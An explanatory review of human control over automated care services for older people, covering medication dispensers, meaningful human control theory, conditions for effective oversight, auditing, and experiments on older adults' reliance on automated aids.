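# Human Control of Automated Public Services for Older People

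## Which public services are automated, and where do people remain in them?

Public bodies now use machines for part of their care for older people, their contact with the public and their decisions. Human control of these services concerns who can understand, halt, correct and answer for the machines. A municipality may place a machine in a kitchen to hand out tablets, a benefits agency may use software to answer its phone line, and an assessment office may use a formula to turn the answers on a form into a budget for help at home. The public body usually promises that a human stays in control, which can mean that a nurse comes within the hour or only that an official signs whatever the screen shows. Researchers use the term "meaningful human control" for a stricter standard, under which the system responds to the relevant human reasons (philosophers call this tracking) and some person understands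 the system and can answer for it (tracing).

### Robots, automated contact and automated decisions

Some machines are used directly with older people, in private homes or care homes. They include companion robots such as Paro, a robotic seal, as well as lifting and walking aids and medication dispensers, which are locked boxes that release each dose at a set time. Humanoid robots get most of the press. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, expects care robots to be one of several technologies used in care, and so far they are a small part of it. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, searched seven databases for studies of people using health-related social robots in real homes. They found 39 and describe the robots' role in home care as still limited. Medication dispensers,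 however, are an ordinary municipal service in the Nordic countries.

Automated contact means phone agents, chat services and kiosks. Local governments in South Korea use CLOVA CareCall, a phone agent from Naver, to call older people who live alone and ask about their meals, sleep and health. Municipal staff follow up on calls that raise concerns.

Some public services automate decisions about who gets help and how much. In Australia, an algorithm converts the answers an assessor records about an older person into a level of funding for home care, and the assessor may not change the result. Swedish municipalities are at an earlier stage. *E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen), found that just under half of the 255 responding municipalities were testing or had introduced AI in social services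 and municipal health care, mostly to look up information, take notes and handle text. Few used it in casework or close to the care itself, though a majority planned to do so next.

Errors look different in the three settings. A robot's mistake happens in the room, often in front of the person it affects. When a phone agent fails, the only sign may be that the caller gave up. A wrong entitlement arrives in a letter that looks like any other, and the error can last for months.

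### The medication dispenser

Socialstyrelsen's *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a case study of three Swedish municipalities, describes how a medicine dispenser works. Staff load a roll of pre-packed sachets every fourteen days and programme the dose times. When a dose is due, the dispenser gives a reminder and pushes out the sachet, already cut open. If the patient does not pull the sachet free within a set time, the dispenser locks the dose away and sends staff an alarm. A travel mode releases sachets early when the patient will be away from home, and a setting determines whether the patient or only staff can use it. The supplier answers the phone round the clock and can connect to the dispenser to fix faults remotely.

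Such a dispenser registers when a sachet leaves it, but not whether the patient swallows the tablets. FinCCHTA (2023), the Finnish unit that assesses health technology, notes that one widely used model lets home care staff follow a client's medication in real time, based on the manufacturer's data. Without a camera, though, staff can only tell whether a sachet was dispensed. Helsinki is trying to address this in a trial with 16 clients. The City of Helsinki's *Helsinki's home care services test out a new way of distributing medication* describes how a carer can use video calls at agreed times to watch some clients take their medicine. The carer can also release a missed dose remotely, which required a home visit with earlier dispensers.

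Swedish municipalities reported 4,924 people with a dispenser in 2026, up by half from 3,280 a year before, and 67 per cent of municipalities offered or were testing them. Socialstyrelsen urges great caution with the head counts because spot checks found wrong figures from several municipalities. A rise of about half is probably real, but its exact size is less certain. Norway has roughly half Sweden's population but more than twice as many users. The Norwegian Board of Health Supervision puts the number at nearly 9,300 in 2023 and over 11,000 in 2024. Dispensers are one type of what Nordic governments call welfare technology, which also includes alarms, sensors and cameras. Norway's directorate of health, Helsedirektoratet, counted 140,797 users of such technology in 2024.

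In all three Swedish municipalities, medication dispensers took less staff time than visits, mainly because care workers travelled less, and the municipalities used most of the time saved to serve more people. Some patients felt safer and more independent, while others lost company. Socialstyrelsen also warns that follow-up can suffer when there are fewer visits. This matters for human control because the visits also served as an unplanned check on the medication system. A care worker who brings the tablets can also notice a bruise, an empty fridge or yesterday's tablets under the chair.

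In a hypothetical case, simpler than most real ones, a council places a locked medication dispenser in the home of an 82-year-old woman. Every morning and evening, it plays a spoken reminder and releases her dose. If she does not take it, the dispenser alerts a nurse. On an ordinary day she takes both doses, so no one else has to act.

### Who may hold control

Several people could still have a hand in her case. What they can do depends heavily on what reaches them.

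| Person or body | What they can usually see | What they can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Older user | The machine, its signals and her own condition; rarely its settings | Take or leave the dose, ask for help, ask for visits instead |
| Family | What they notice on visits and calls; seldom the machine's records | Help with the machine, warn the service; decide only if the older user or the law gives them that power |
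| Care worker | The person, the home and any alert on a work phone | Visit, give help by hand, report that the machine no longer suits |
| Staff reviewer | The case file, the alerts and colleagues' reports | Check the machine's action or result, and change it where the rules allow |
| Remote operator | A camera image or the state of the device, often only briefly | Send someone, mend a fault, in some systems release a dose |
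| Agency that sets the rules | Statistics, complaints and inspection findings; hardly ever one person's day | Set who qualifies, where alerts go and whether staff may depart from a result |

The staff reviewer is whichever official, assessor, nurse or carer is meant to check what the machine does or decides, so one nurse can appear in two rows of the table. In other services, such as night cameras, several people share a single row. In 2026 Swedish municipalities reported 4,974 older people in ordinary housing under digital night supervision. In the three municipalities of the case study, this meant a camera that staff switch on for between a few seconds and a minute, within an agreed window. If the viewer cannot see the person, the viewer may wait and look again before calling out the night patrol. In one municipality the patrol staff view the camera themselves, on work phones. Another uses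 night staff at a care home, and the third uses an outside company. In those two, a viewer who sees an empty bed cannot go to the home, and whoever does go has only the viewer's report to rely on.

A needs assessor decides whether a camera or a visit should meet the need, and reviews that decision every one or two years. Between reviews, the service depends on care workers, relatives and the older users themselves to report changes. The assessor's role may shrink, as six in ten municipalities in the Socialstyrelsen survey expect a new social services law to lead them to offer more welfare technology, especially safety alarms, without a prior needs assessment. This would make help easier to get, but it would also remove an opportunity for a professional to check whether the device suits the person.

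A list of people with powers on paper is weak evidence that anyone uses them. In 2024 Norway's county governors inspected how municipalities used dispensers for older people living at home. They checked whether staff had assessed each patient for the machine, trained the patient and followed up. *Systematikk i arbeidet + menneskelig nærhet = trygge pasienter* (2026), an article in the care workers' trade magazine Helsefagarbeideren, reports that the governors visited 51 municipalities and found breaches of the law in 29. These figures don't give a national rate, since inspectors often go where they expect trouble. The pattern of faults is more informative. *Innspill Helsereformutvalget* (2026), from the supervision board Helsetilsynet, reports that responsibilities could be unclear, that staff varied in how they passed on what they had observed, and that many municipalities had poor control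 of their own services. Patients were generally satisfied, but that doesn't show the services were well controlled, since a patient has little means of knowing whether anyone reads the alarms.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is in the loop if a machine's action waits for that person's decision, and on the loop if the machine goes ahead while the person watches and can step in. People are out of the loop if the action takes effect with nobody placed to intervene. Everyday usage is looser, and "human in the loop" commonly covers any arrangement in which a person must or can act before or while the system takes effect, so the phrase does not specify whether anyone has to act.

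Robot designers make similar distinctions, which they call levels of autonomy. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025), a review of robots that help partly through social interaction, describes one level at which the user must agree before the robot acts, and another at which the robot announces its action and continues unless the user objects. Asking first keeps the user aware and in charge, but requires more exchanges with the robot. The second approach is less work for the user, but it relies on them to object when they may not have heard the announcement. At a higher level, the robot acts with little or no human input.

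One device can operate at several of these levels at once. The 82-year-old woman is in the loop for swallowing her tablets, since nothing happens unless she does it. The nurse is out of the loop when the dispenser releases the dose at its programmed time. If the dispenser then locks away an untaken dose, the alarm alerts the nurse afterwards so that she can deal with the consequence. If the council bought the Helsinki model, the nurse would be in the loop for releasing that dose again. A claim that the service "has a human in the loop" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which person and which action.

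People can intervene in an automated service by stopping it, overriding it or appealing against a decision. A stop halts the machine at once and puts nothing in its place, so a woman who unplugs her tablet dispenser still has no tablets. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a hoist that halts halfway leaves someone hanging in a sling. An override replaces the machine's output or plan with a person's own, as when a nurse visits and gives the dose by hand. An appeal asks someone to review a decision already made, which may stand while the older user waits. If the woman complains that the council should never have replaced her visits with a machine, the dispenser will probably keep running in the meantime.

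### Relying on a machine, rightly and wrongly

Having the power to intervene is of little use to someone who sees no reason to. Reliance means acting, or not acting, because of a machine's output or actions. It isn't wrong in itself, since a dispenser that nobody relied on would be a waste of money. Over-reliance is following the machine when it is wrong and the person could have known or checked. Suppose a doctor stops one of the woman's drugs on Monday and the roll in the dispenser still contains it on Tuesday. If she takes the sachet without having heard of the change, it would be unfair to call that over-reliance. The term could fairly apply to the nurse who had the doctor's message on her screen, because she could have known about the change. Under-use is the opposite error, ignoring or refusing the machine when it is right, as when the woman leaves a correct dose in the tray because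 she distrusts the dispenser's voice.

Two further terms, which writers often confuse, describe how such errors come about. Automation bias is giving a machine's suggestion more weight than the other evidence warrants. For example, a nurse's screen records every dose as taken, the patient's daughter phones to say there are tablets on the floor, and the nurse believes the screen. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. A nurse who stops opening the dispenser's log after six weeks without an alarm may be complacent or sensible, depending on how often such dispensers fail without raising an alarm, which nurses seldom know.

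### What changes with age

Some common changes with age affect whether a person can use a service's controls. Close-up vision tends to become less sharp and less sensitive to contrast, so a person may be unable to read grey lettering on a small display. Hearing usually fades first at high pitches, where many alarms sit, and speech becomes harder to follow over a television. Stiff or weak fingers make small buttons and tight packaging difficult. Working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind while using them, often declines too, which makes a spoken menu of six options harder to use than a printed one. Apart from any loss of ability, a person who has never used a touchscreen may not know that a picture on it is a button.

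These tendencies hold across a population but predict little about any one person. According to the 2025 review of assistive robots, older people differ widely in health, physical and cognitive ability, education, culture, personality and living arrangements. An 82-year-old woman may have worked as a programmer, while her 70-year-old neighbour cannot open a sachet. Helsinki began its trial for people like the neighbour, using a dispenser that serves tablets in a cup, and FinCCHTA advises services to select dispenser users carefully. But in the Swedish municipalities, needs changed after installation, and a dispenser that suited someone at first could later stop suiting them.

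## What makes human control more than nominal?

A dispenser that no longer suits its user may still have a stop button and a nurse on call. Whether these provide control depends on what happens when someone uses them. People concerned about autonomous weapons faced this problem first, and researchers have since applied their answer to cars, hospitals and care robots.

### From weapons to a theory of control

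An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has launched it. The disarmament group Article 36 proposed that such weapons stay under meaningful human control. In its words, "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support among states and scholars, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required, so engineers had little to build from.

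In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory of such control. They start by arguing that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may influence some parts of a process but not the part that matters morally. An operator whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on has a causal role, but lacks the information and the options to do anything else. Even someone who acts deliberately may not properly understand what the machine can do.

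Their positive account borrows from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which means that the process that led to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger in trouble outside and agree that they ought to help, but still be unable to leave the house. Their decisions don't respond to reasons they accept. A brainwashed person's behaviour does respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's.

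Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" in Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility beyond one person's mind to include machines, staff, interfaces and rules. They turn the theory's requirement that the process respond to reasons into the tracking condition, and its requirement that the person own the process into the tracing condition. The theory suits this purpose because it doesn't base responsibility on a special human power exempt from ordinary causes. People can therefore remain responsible for a task they hand to a machine.

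### Tracking: would the service change if the reasons changed?

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with software that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software did well, but researchers found that it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures rather than the animal, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

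A system is under meaningful human control only if it would register the difference if the morally relevant facts were different, and would act differently if the relevant people had different reasons. Both conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a long record of good results cannot show that a system meets them unless circumstances varied during that time.

Suppose the drug that the 82-year-old woman's doctor stopped on Monday, which is still in the roll, is a blood-pressure tablet that had been making her dizzy. The dispenser releases whatever is in the roll, so it gave her the right tablets until Monday only because nobody had changed the prescription. Unless the doctor's decision can change what the dispenser releases, she could keep getting the stopped tablet until the next refill. Tracking applies to the whole arrangement, so the dispenser itself need not understand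 dizziness. A nurse who reads the doctor's message and replaces the roll can respond to the change when the dispenser cannot.

How quickly the service must respond depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers must choose a reasonable threshold, and they expect a robot in health care to respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. They add that designers can simplify the surroundings instead of improving the machine, such as by giving automated vehicles their own lanes so that the vehicles never meet a cyclist. A council can similarly keep out of the dispenser any drugs whose doses change often.

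More advanced machines could do part of the tracking themselves. Wilson (2022) argues in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* that a robot helping an older person should recognise that person's needs and preferences, adjust how much it helps, and explain why. Too much help can feel like pressure, and too little leaves the person stuck. Wilson's system uses speech and gaze direction to judge whether a user wants a hint or would rather carry on alone. A locked box that runs on a timer does none of this, so the staff responsible for it have to do it all.

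### Tracing: does anyone understand it and answer for it?

A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of a crash but is still responsible, because the crash traces back to an earlier, sober choice to drink and then drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to machines, but trace a machine's effects back to other people. Their tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame or question them for those effects.

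"At once" means that the same person must understand the system and accept responsibility for it. In one of their military cases, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both conditions, so the system is outside meaningful human control. A dispenser service can fail in the same way if the supplier's engineers know that the log records only the removal of a sachet, while the council's manager accepts responsibility for the patients but takes "dispensed" to mean "swallowed".

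Tracing does not require a nurse to approve each dose. Some writers on weapons insist on a human decision shortly before every attack, while others think careful planning beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second view in principle, though they doubt that present military procedures meet the standard. Control can operate at a distance in time and space, but it brings a duty to check in advance. A pilot should find out before take-off whether the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency, and designers should make that check feasible. By the same logic, a nurse who agrees to be on call should ask what she can do from her phone, and the council should be able to tell her.

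### Calvert's map of near and far control

If someone "in the design or use" of a system must meet a condition, that condition is hard to apply without a list of those people. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) provides a way to make the list. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and health care, compared it with related ideas such as certification and contestable AI, and derived nine principles. The framework built on these principles arranges people by their distance from the machine.

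The machine and its user are at the centre and share operational control. A remote supervisor is at the edge of this inner group. The designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the physical surroundings are further out. Government, regulators and society at large are furthest away. For the dispenser, the centre is the woman and the box in her kitchen, with the on-call nurse at its edge. The supplier and the staff who train her come next, followed by the council's rule-makers and the inspectors.

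Calvert then asks how each of them can improve control over time. People close to the machine learn by using it, as a nurse does when she discovers which alarms usually mean someone is in the shower. People further away have to decide on changes such as new software, better training or a stricter rule. Calvert wants evaluation to continue after a system goes into use, so that these decisions are based on what happened in practice.

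Calvert also adds redundancy, a backup for when control near the machine weakens or fails, and says the earlier theory lacked it. This is probably the most useful addition for care services. A council applying the framework would have to notice that a dispenser removes the backup that home visits provided, and decide what, if anything, should replace the visits.

The framework also has a gap in health care, where Calvert found no worked-out version of it. Calvert's explanation is that health care already has a clear human controller. That is true of a surgeon operating a surgical robot, but much less true when a medication dispenser releases a dose while the nurse is looking after somebody else.

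### What the person on duty needs

Tracking and tracing concern the whole arrangement, while Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the person whose job is to oversee the machine. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and work out what a person needs in order to reduce it reliably. They define an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold.

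Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button has a broken wire or the workplace ignores the overseer's decisions by default. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective interventions "pseudo-options". Epistemic access means knowing enough, even if imperfectly, about what the machine is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.

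Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reliable machines make it harder to stay attentive, because it is rational to attend to other work when alarms rarely sound. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected. Bad character can undermine these intentions, but so can holding two conflicting roles, such as protecting patients and keeping down the number of visits.

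Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. They consider oversight effective when the person has this responsibility and also has fitting intentions. A service can meet either this standard or the tracking condition without meeting the other. For example, an alert, well-informed nurse can do little about a prescription change that nobody sends her, and a carefully designed service may have an exhausted nurse on duty.

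### Two councils with the same dispenser

Imagine two councils that buy an identical dispenser. Both models have a red stop button, and both councils advertise a nurse on call.

| Condition | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A doctor's change reaches the nurse the same day, and staff replace the roll | The change waits in a letter until the next refill |
| Tracing | A named manager knows what the log leaves out and answers to families for the service | The supplier knows what the log leaves out; the manager answers to families but does not |
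| Causal power | The nurse can hold back a dose remotely or send a carer | The nurse can only phone the supplier, who mends faults but may not alter treatment |
| Epistemic access | One screen shows medicines, alarms and any use of the stop button | The screen lists missed doses, and a stopped dispenser disappears from the list |
| Self-control | Forty homes per nurse, proper breaks, regular drills | Six hundred homes per nurse, frequent double shifts |
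| Fitting intentions | The manager judges the nurse on patients' safety | The manager judges the nurse on visits avoided |

Suppose the woman whose doctor has stopped her blood-pressure tablet lives in Council B. On Tuesday morning she takes the sachet, feels dizzy and presses the red button. The dispenser halts, as it should, but it also stops releasing her other medicines. A halted dispenser sends no alarms, so the nurse's screen shows nothing wrong. When her daughter rings the on-call number on Thursday, the nurse answers promptly, sees no missed doses on the screen and reassures her. The button and the on-call line have both worked as advertised, but the woman is still not getting her other medicines.

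If she had lived in Council A, the nurse would have held back Tuesday's sachet and sent a carer with the right tablets. If the message had gone astray, pressing the button would at least have led to a phone call. Council A's version is imperfect and costs more. It is adequate for this drug because a delay of some hours is tolerable, but the same delay might be unacceptable for a strong painkiller.

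Council B would have to fix more than one row of the table to repair its service. If the nurse could hold back doses but had no medicine list, she would have to guess which sachets to stop. The list alone would let her see the error but not stop it.

### Whose reasons should the system track?

The Council A example is easy because everyone in it wants the same thing, but people's aims often conflict. Suppose the woman takes a water tablet each morning, but on Thursdays she would like to take it after lunch because the bus to her friend's house has no toilet. The nurse wants her to take doses at regular times and never two close together. The agency wants fewer visits and calls. When the dispenser locks away the untaken dose at nine o'clock, its behaviour reflects the nurse's reason and also suits the agency, provided nobody has to drive out, but it takes no account of the woman's reason.

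Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system must track. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, which can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, and need not always include the operator's. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad goals. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason. In care, a dispenser service that faithfully tracked a council's wish to save money could therefore meet the tracking condition while serving its users badly, unless someone first argues that the users' reasons are among the relevant ones.

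In medicine, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviews how writers use the concept and argues that patients, as well as clinicians and designers, should have control. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) goes further and asks what stops patients' reasons from reaching a system at all. It warns that institutions easily mistake dominant reasons for relevant ones.

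The main case is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids and shows the score to clinicians and pharmacists next to the patient's record. Critics say it counts long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy as a warning sign, although people in the countryside often have no choice. One hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the womb lining, because of a high score, and gave her no chance to explain. Her record included her pet's medication. Clinicians may depart from the score, but they then risk legal liability and even the loss of their licence. The system therefore serves the goal of fewer prescriptions but neglects patients' reasons and, to a considerable extent, doctors' reasons too.

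Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which patients go unheard. Staff may treat a patient as a source of data instead of someone with something to tell them. Patients whom staff repeatedly dismiss may lose confidence in their own account. Others stay confident but say little because they expect nobody to listen. Some research supports the worry, finding that clinicians often close off conversation after a troubling score. The claims that patients then doubt themselves or keep quiet rest more on argument than on measurement. They are still plausible for a woman whose dispenser sends reports about her twice a day while nobody asks her anything, and they give a council reason to be careful about reading silence as contentment.

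Carers have reasons too, and these go beyond preventing harm. In *Out of control*, a chapter of the 2024 *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Peeters objects that work on meaningful human control focuses on who can override whom. Peeters draws on virtue ethics, the tradition that asks what sort of person one should become. Carers develop empathy and reciprocity (a fair balance of giving and receiving) by practising them, and a robot that takes over the central part of care may remove the chance to do so. On this view, control over a care robot includes carers' control over their own moral development.

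Peeters's point has a practical side, although the chapter gives it little attention. A nurse who has visited the woman at home will understand a missed Thursday dose better than one who has only seen her alarms. But the chapter does not resolve the conflict between user, nurse and agency, and it adds another interest to that conflict. Its suggestions, such as robots that ask carers about their own exhaustion, have yet to be tested, as Peeters acknowledges.

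A better approach is to divide the decisions rather than look for one party whose reasons should always win. The woman should decide whether to take the tablet. Research on care robots gives this some support. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a summary of work on values in human-robot interaction, reports that participants accepted repeated medication reminders but rejected physical restraint outright, and that some older adults insisted on a right to decline a robot's suggestions. The nurse is better placed to judge whether a dose at one o'clock is safe. The agency may decide how many visits it can afford, but that decision should not determine what happens when one tablet is late. This division assumes that the woman can weigh the matter, and dementia or a dispute among relatives would complicate it.

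The tracking condition can also show whose reasons a service currently follows. The test is to change one party's reasons, keep the others' the same, and see whether the service changes. If the woman asks for a later dose on Thursdays and nothing changes, but a cut in the travel budget alters everyone's alarm settings within a week, the service is tracking the agency's reasons.

### The person who takes the blame

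When a service like Council B's goes wrong, an investigation will find that a nurse took a call on Thursday and did nothing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a position like hers a "moral crumple zone". Elish studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and their press coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator, and it can arise by accident or by intention.

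The conditions for effective oversight explain why this is unfair. If responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, the nurse in Council B was hardly responsible for the woman's missing medicines, whatever her job description said. Tracing responsibility leads instead to whoever decided that a stopped dispenser should disappear from the list, and to the manager who accepted the arrangement without checking it. The user can also end up in the crumple zone if the file records that she "failed to comply".

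People in such a position may not feel responsible either. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one. A drone task cannot show how nurses feel after a medication error, but it does suggest that naming someone as the responsible human will not by itself make them feel responsible. *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making* (Beck, Gerndt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this feeling may be necessary alongside the responsibility itself.

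Fear of blame also changes what people do beforehand. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but they see a danger in requiring staff to file a report each time they override a machine. Staff may let a wrong result stand if they doubt they could justify the override on paper. The doctors who use NarxCare face a severe form of this problem, because following the score is legally safer. A council that wants its nurses to intervene should therefore be as ready to question a nurse for doing nothing as for holding back a dose.

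### Can anyone audit it?

Critics have complained since the weapons debate that meaningful human control is too vague a concept to use. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control a legal perspective* (2024), a chapter on military AI, describes it as relatively indeterminate and hard to apply in practice. Hille, Hummel and Braun concluded that health care does not yet have a robust version. Even Veluwenkamp (2022), who is sympathetic to the concept, spends half of *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* clearing up an ambiguity in it. An inspector could fairly ask how to fail a council for responding "insufficiently" to "relevant" reasons. If no service can fail, a council can claim to have meaningful human control without changing anything it does.

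Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is intentional, since different settings need different amounts of power and knowledge, and effectiveness comes in degrees. This is a reasonable defence of a general definition, but it doesn't help the inspector much, because they also don't say how much is enough in a given setting.

Researchers have already made parts of meaningful human control measurable. Calvert describes a method for scoring the tracing condition in automated driving. It treats driver, vehicle and traffic environment separately, then estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops in which participants helped design oversight work, and turns the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues into guidance for people who build the screens. Both show that the terms can be tied to particular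 people, tasks and displays, though neither shows that the resulting services are safer.

An inspector could test a dispenser in the same way. The inspector could change a test patient's prescription and time how long the old sachets keep coming, then press the stop button to see whether a phone rings anywhere. The inspector could also show the night nurse a row of doses marked "dispensed", ask whether the patient has swallowed them, and check whether the nurse's targets reward avoiding visits. Council B would fail all of these tests. The Norwegian county governors' inspections of dispenser services were a step in this direction.

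An audit depends on two decisions made outside it. Somebody must set thresholds in advance, such as removing a discontinued drug from the dispenser within four hours, so that inspectors can apply them and others can dispute them. Somebody must also decide whose reasons count for which decisions, which no measurement can settle. The critics are right that the concept cannot make these choices for a council. But once the council has written them down, an inspector can check whether the service follows them.

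Sterz and colleagues require all four of their conditions together, so a high score for one cannot make up for the absence of another. The inspector should therefore look at the lowest score first. An average could give Council B a respectable result if its nurses were well rested and well meaning, even though none of them could hold back a tablet.

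## Do older people rely on automation more than younger people do?

A nurse who can hold back a tablet will do so only if somebody notices that it is the wrong one, and the only person present may be the older person using the dispenser. Whether she notices depends partly on how much she relies on it. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) describes two conflicting views of older people's reliance on automation. Experimental psychologists often conclude that older people trust machines too much and depend on them too heavily, while the popular stereotype is that they don't want new technology at all.

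Experiments that compare age groups have found no consistent difference in how much older and younger people rely on automation. In some, older people followed a faulty aid more than younger people did, in others they made less use of a good one, and in several the groups hardly differed. In most of these experiments, researchers give students and retired volunteers the same computer task, add an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, and record when people follow it.

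### Medicines, luggage, deer and targets

The clearest case of older people relying too much on automation comes from an experiment with simulated medication. *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, a 2005 review by Ho, Kiff and colleagues from the engineering company Honeywell, describes this earlier experiment by Ho, in which a computer told older and younger people which drug to take, when, and how much. The computer sometimes missed a dose or gave the wrong amount. Older participants trusted it more and made more errors as a result. They skipped doses when no reminder came and took wrong doses when the computer told them to. This happened most when the computer was highly reliable, but it was also frequent when the computer was right only 67.5% of the time. The review also cites a flight simulation by Vincenzi and Mouloua in which participants did three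 tasks at once, one of them automated. Older participants were less likely than younger ones to notice and correct the automation's failures.

An experiment on airport luggage screening suggested instead that older people rely on automation less than younger people do. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, had 45 younger and 45 older adults search simulated X-ray images for threats. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid that flagged 90% of the bags containing a threat and 25% of the harmless ones. The aid improved younger people's ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, but not older people's. McCarley and colleagues take this as a sign that the older group used the aid's advice too little. It made little difference whether the advice came before or after the image.

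Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, found a more complicated pattern. Sixty adults aged 18 to 24 and sixty aged 65 to 75 operated a simulated harvester for an hour, using the arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside a box while also avoiding deer. An automated alarm was meant to warn them of deer. Participants could check it by holding down the space bar, which showed them the field but disabled the arrow keys. The alarm was right in 229 of 240 fifteen-second intervals, or 95.4%. Ten of its 11 errors were false alarms for half of the participants and missed deer for the other half.

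When the alarm sounded, older participants looked at the field more often than younger ones, so they relied on the alarm less. When it was silent, the age groups relied on it about equally. Both groups gradually learned which kind of error to expect and adjusted their checking to match, but the older group took longer.

*The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016) found no significant age difference in how people responded to an automated aid's errors. Forty younger adults and 42 adults aged 65 to 75 had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a grid while watching for a radio call sign. The aid listed the distances between units, and on one trial in five the distances were wrong. With a version of the aid that ranked the three best pairs, younger people chose correctly on 80% of the trials where it was right, and older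 people on 73%. When it was wrong, both groups chose correctly on 44% of trials.

Leidheiser treats that fall in accuracy as evidence of complacency, because people who checked the aid against the grid should be less affected by its errors. This measure is indirect, since a wrong answer could come from someone who never checked or from someone who checked and still got it wrong. The older group also had 20 seconds for each trial, while the younger group had 10. The extra time allowed for slower responses but may have removed some of the pressure under which an age difference would appear.

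### When is it a mistake to ignore an alarm?

The older people in these experiments relied on the aid too little if they followed it less often than they should have. How often people should follow an alarm depends on how common the danger is. Suppose 10% of bags hold a threat, and 1,000 bags pass through a scanner with the aid that McCarley and colleagues used.

| | Bags with a threat | Harmless bags | All bags |
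|---|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 90 | 225 | 315 |
| Aid stays silent | 10 | 675 | 685 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 315 alarms are right, or about 29%. In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of bags with a threat, the share of alarms that are right is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which here is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.225). The same aid's alarms would be right 78% of the time if half of all bags held a threat, but less than 4% of the time if one bag in a hundred did. In this example, the aid is much more reliable when it raises no alarm, because the bag is then harmless more than 98% of the time.

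Suppose two screeners, Ana and Ruth, use this aid. Ana opens every bag it flags, so she finds 90 threats and searches 225 harmless bags. Ruth looks at each flagged image first and opens 130 of the bags, of which 85 hold a threat. She relies on the alarm less than half as often as Ana does and avoids searching 180 harmless bags, but she also lets through five threats that the aid had found. Ruth under-relies on the aid for those five bags, while Ana over-relies on it whenever the image would have shown her that the alarm was wrong. If the threat is a bomb and a search takes two minutes, Ana's policy may still be better. A researcher who counted only how often each woman agreed with the aid would learn very little about which of them used it well.

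*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) makes the same distinction between reliance and over-reliance for chatbots. An experiment can separate the two only if it records what people do both when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

McCarley and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by measuring sensitivity, which is how well a person separates dangerous bags from harmless ones, regardless of how ready that person is to call a bag dangerous. Younger people improved with the same aid, so the older group probably missed a benefit it could have given them. Under-use is a likely explanation, though people would also have gained nothing if they followed the aid when it was wrong and ignored it when it was right.

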